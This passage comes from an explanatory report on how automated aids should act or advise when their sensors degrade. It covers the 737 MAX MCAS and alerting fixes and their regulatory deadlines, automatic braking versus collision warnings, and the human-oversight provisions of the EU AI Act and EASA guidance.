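Pilots' associations asked for a procedure to silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA agreed that the shaking could distract a crew but declined to add the procedure. Some pilots could not easily reach the breakers from their seats, the extra steps would lengthen an already demanding checklist, and a pilot who pulled the wrong breaker might create another hazard. The FAA also found that the new software had removed the largest source of excessive workload, and that the shaking did not make the aircraft harder to control. It considered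 requests to silence the overspeed warning outside the scope of the order.

The 2020 order did give pilots some additional information by requiring a working "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which indicates that the two angle-of-attack readings don't match. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to have this alert, but had mistakenly linked it to an optional gauge, so aircraft without the gauge lacked it. The alert appears when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. A steady difference of 7 degrees would shut down MCAS and turn on its failure lights, but would not trigger this alert. MCAS therefore stops acting at a smaller difference than the one needed to tell pilots which readings disagree.

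The order also added a note to the checklist for unreliable airspeed, telling pilots to follow the flight director only on the display that has reliable data. The crew of Air France 447 faced a similar problem when their flight director gave commands based on bad speeds. The note limits which advice pilots should use, but it works only if they reach the checklist and correctly identify the display with reliable data.

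Two years later, in December 2022, Congress went further with a law, now part of the U.S. Code, that requires the 737 MAX to have a synthetic angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed alerts, or equivalent changes. The synthetic system estimates the angle of attack from other measurements, which can help show which of two sensors is wrong. According to Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026), the new system is meant to simplify what pilots see and prevent false warnings.

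Congress tied the deadlines to the approval of the largest model, the 737-10. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out the intervals, and Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, reports that the approval came on 20 October 2026:

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2020 | The FAA orders the new MCAS software |
| 29 December 2022 | Congress requires the alerting changes |
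| 20 October 2026 | The FAA approves the 737-10, which starts both deadlines |
| 20 October 2027 | New 737 MAX aircraft need the changes to receive an airworthiness certificate |
| 20 October 2029 | No 737 MAX may fly without the changes |

As of December 2026, older aircraft can still fly without the new alerting equipment. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* told airlines to expect instructions for installing the hardware, including a new cockpit panel, after the 737-10's approval. Boeing must pay for the changes. The FAA approved the smallest model, the 737-7, on 3 August 2026. The improvements the agency required included updated flight-control software and crew alerting (FAA, 2026).

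Fixing the automatic action first made sense because it could overpower the pilots and the false alerts could not. But the final deadline for fixing the alerts comes almost nine years after the order on MCAS, and a crew with a failed sensor may face a false stall warning in the meantime. The two alerting changes also carry different risks. If the synthetic estimate is right, it can remove a false alert before the crew has to deal with it. A shut-off control, like the one that 14 CFR 25.1322 requires for faulty alerts, depends on the pilots to recognise that the alert is false, and if they are wrong, they lose a real stall warning.

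### Automatic braking and collision warnings

Cars allow a direct comparison between acting and advising, because automatic braking and collision warnings often use the same camera or radar. A false warning may startle or annoy the driver, but false braking can cause a rear-end collision, so a car should need stronger evidence to brake than to warn.

The earlier example of a collision warning system shows what this means for degraded sensors. It had a sensitivity (d′) of 5, and 1 traffic event in 1,000 would have led to a collision. Suppose drivers will accept warnings if one in six is true, but automatic braking must be right four times in five. Now suppose dirt on the sensor lowers d′ to 3.5, and the designer adjusts the thresholds to keep the same shares of true outputs:

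| Output | Share that must be true | Collisions detected, clean sensor | Collisions detected, dirty sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1 in 6 | 99% | 80% |
| Braking | 4 in 5 | 93% | 42% |

With the dirty sensor, the car would brake for fewer than half of impending collisions but could still warn of four in five. This supports the usual order, in which an aid with poor data keeps warning the operator in cases where it should no longer act.

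That conclusion can reverse when there is little time to respond. At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 21 metres before braking. On a dry road, with a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, stopping takes another 12 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car will reach the pedestrian before a warned driver can brake. Automatic braking that started at once could stop the car with 8 metres to spare. If the obstacle is 60 metres away, the driver has almost two seconds to look and judge before having to respond. Advice is more useful at that distance than at 20 metres, where only automatic action can help.

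Vehicle rules are stricter about false braking than about false warnings, reflecting the greater harm that false braking can do. United Nations Regulation No. 152, on emergency braking in cars, requires manufacturers to minimise false warnings but to avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent. The US standard on automatic emergency braking, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopted in 2024, includes tests for false braking in which the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars, but it has no equivalent test for false warnings.

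When sensing is degraded, the US standard mainly requires the car to notify the driver. Under the standard as adopted, the car must continuously check for malfunctions, including those caused only by a blocked sensor, and light an indicator if the system can no longer meet its performance requirements. The car does not have to stop braking or issuing warnings, so manufacturers can keep whichever function still works. However, an indicator alone may not tell the driver which function has been lost.

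### What rules on AI assistance require

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight one of its main protections. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias.

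Article 14 does not require a system to stop giving advice when conditions leave its design range. A provider could withhold output to make oversight effective, but could also choose a warning or a stop button. The article's most specific limit on the use of advice concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, the organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule limits what people do with a doubtful match, but the system may still show it.

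A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers' errors are reasonably independent. If each confirms 40 percent of false matches and their errors are fully independent, both will confirm 16 percent. If the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, the rate stays at 40 percent. Working together with a partner did not help Skitka's students reject wrong instructions, but the Act requires each reviewer to confirm the match separately.

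Mitchell and colleagues object that frameworks for overseeing AI list what overseers must be able to do but give little attention to whether they can realistically do it at each decision. They also argue that long use of AI can weaken the skills oversight requires. They propose changes to the systems, such as deliberate pauses at important points, and to the workplace, such as rotating overseers and giving them practice without the AI.

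EASA's recent guidance covers some of the same concerns. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA says that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It asks for a workable human role that covers training, alerting, override and recovery, and suggests that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. Developers must also show that an AI system performs safely within its declared operational domain, the conditions for which they have specified it.

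This gives regulators a boundary to check, but EASA does not specify in its paper what an AI system may still display after crossing that boundary. EASA asks how developers will detect and manage declining performance or changes in the data after the system enters service. A developer could answer by hiding the advice, labelling it as doubtful or handing the task to the pilot. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation.

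EASA is more specific about AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification, EASA's process for showing that it is fit for use, if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. It does need qualification if people rely on the output for a safety-related task without such verification. Under this approach, having a person involved is not enough to make an unreliable tool acceptable. A maintenance engineer who reads an AI's diagnosis and approves it would not be verifying it independently, but one who measured the part separately might be.

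Human oversight also becomes less available as automation increases. At EASA's Level 2, an AI system makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically while a person oversees it. At Level 3, a person may have little or no opportunity to intervene in real time. EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to Level 3 in June, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. Designers of those systems can't rely on a person to filter out bad outputs, so they have to build limits into the system itself.

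### The case for keeping doubtful advice

The 737 MAX could fly safely without MCAS, but operators often depend more heavily on an aid's advice. If a fire has destroyed all but one of a tank's level sensors, the remaining reading may be wrong, but hiding it leaves the operator to guess. The operator may also be in a worse position than the aid to judge the situation, as the controller at Überlingen was compared with the collision-avoidance systems on the two aircraft.

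Limiting an aid's actions can make its advice more valuable. When a designer takes control of a valve away from an aid, the operator has to decide when to open it, perhaps after months without practice. If the designer removes the aid's recommendation at the same time, the operator gets a new task and loses the aid's help with it. A designer who plans the two limits separately may not notice this, because each can look reasonable by itself.

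This argument can be strong, as in the case of the ship's officer in fog. Suppose the fog also lowers the aid's reliability from 90 to 60 percent. If the officer can check advice as well as before, they will be right about 75 percent of the time with the aid and 60 percent without it.

However, this argument depends on the operator's ability to check the advice. With the table's figures for advice that is harder to check, accuracy with the aid is only 62 percent, barely better than with no advice. When an aid is the last source of help, its correct advice is more valuable, but the operator has nothing left to check it against and so can't detect its errors.
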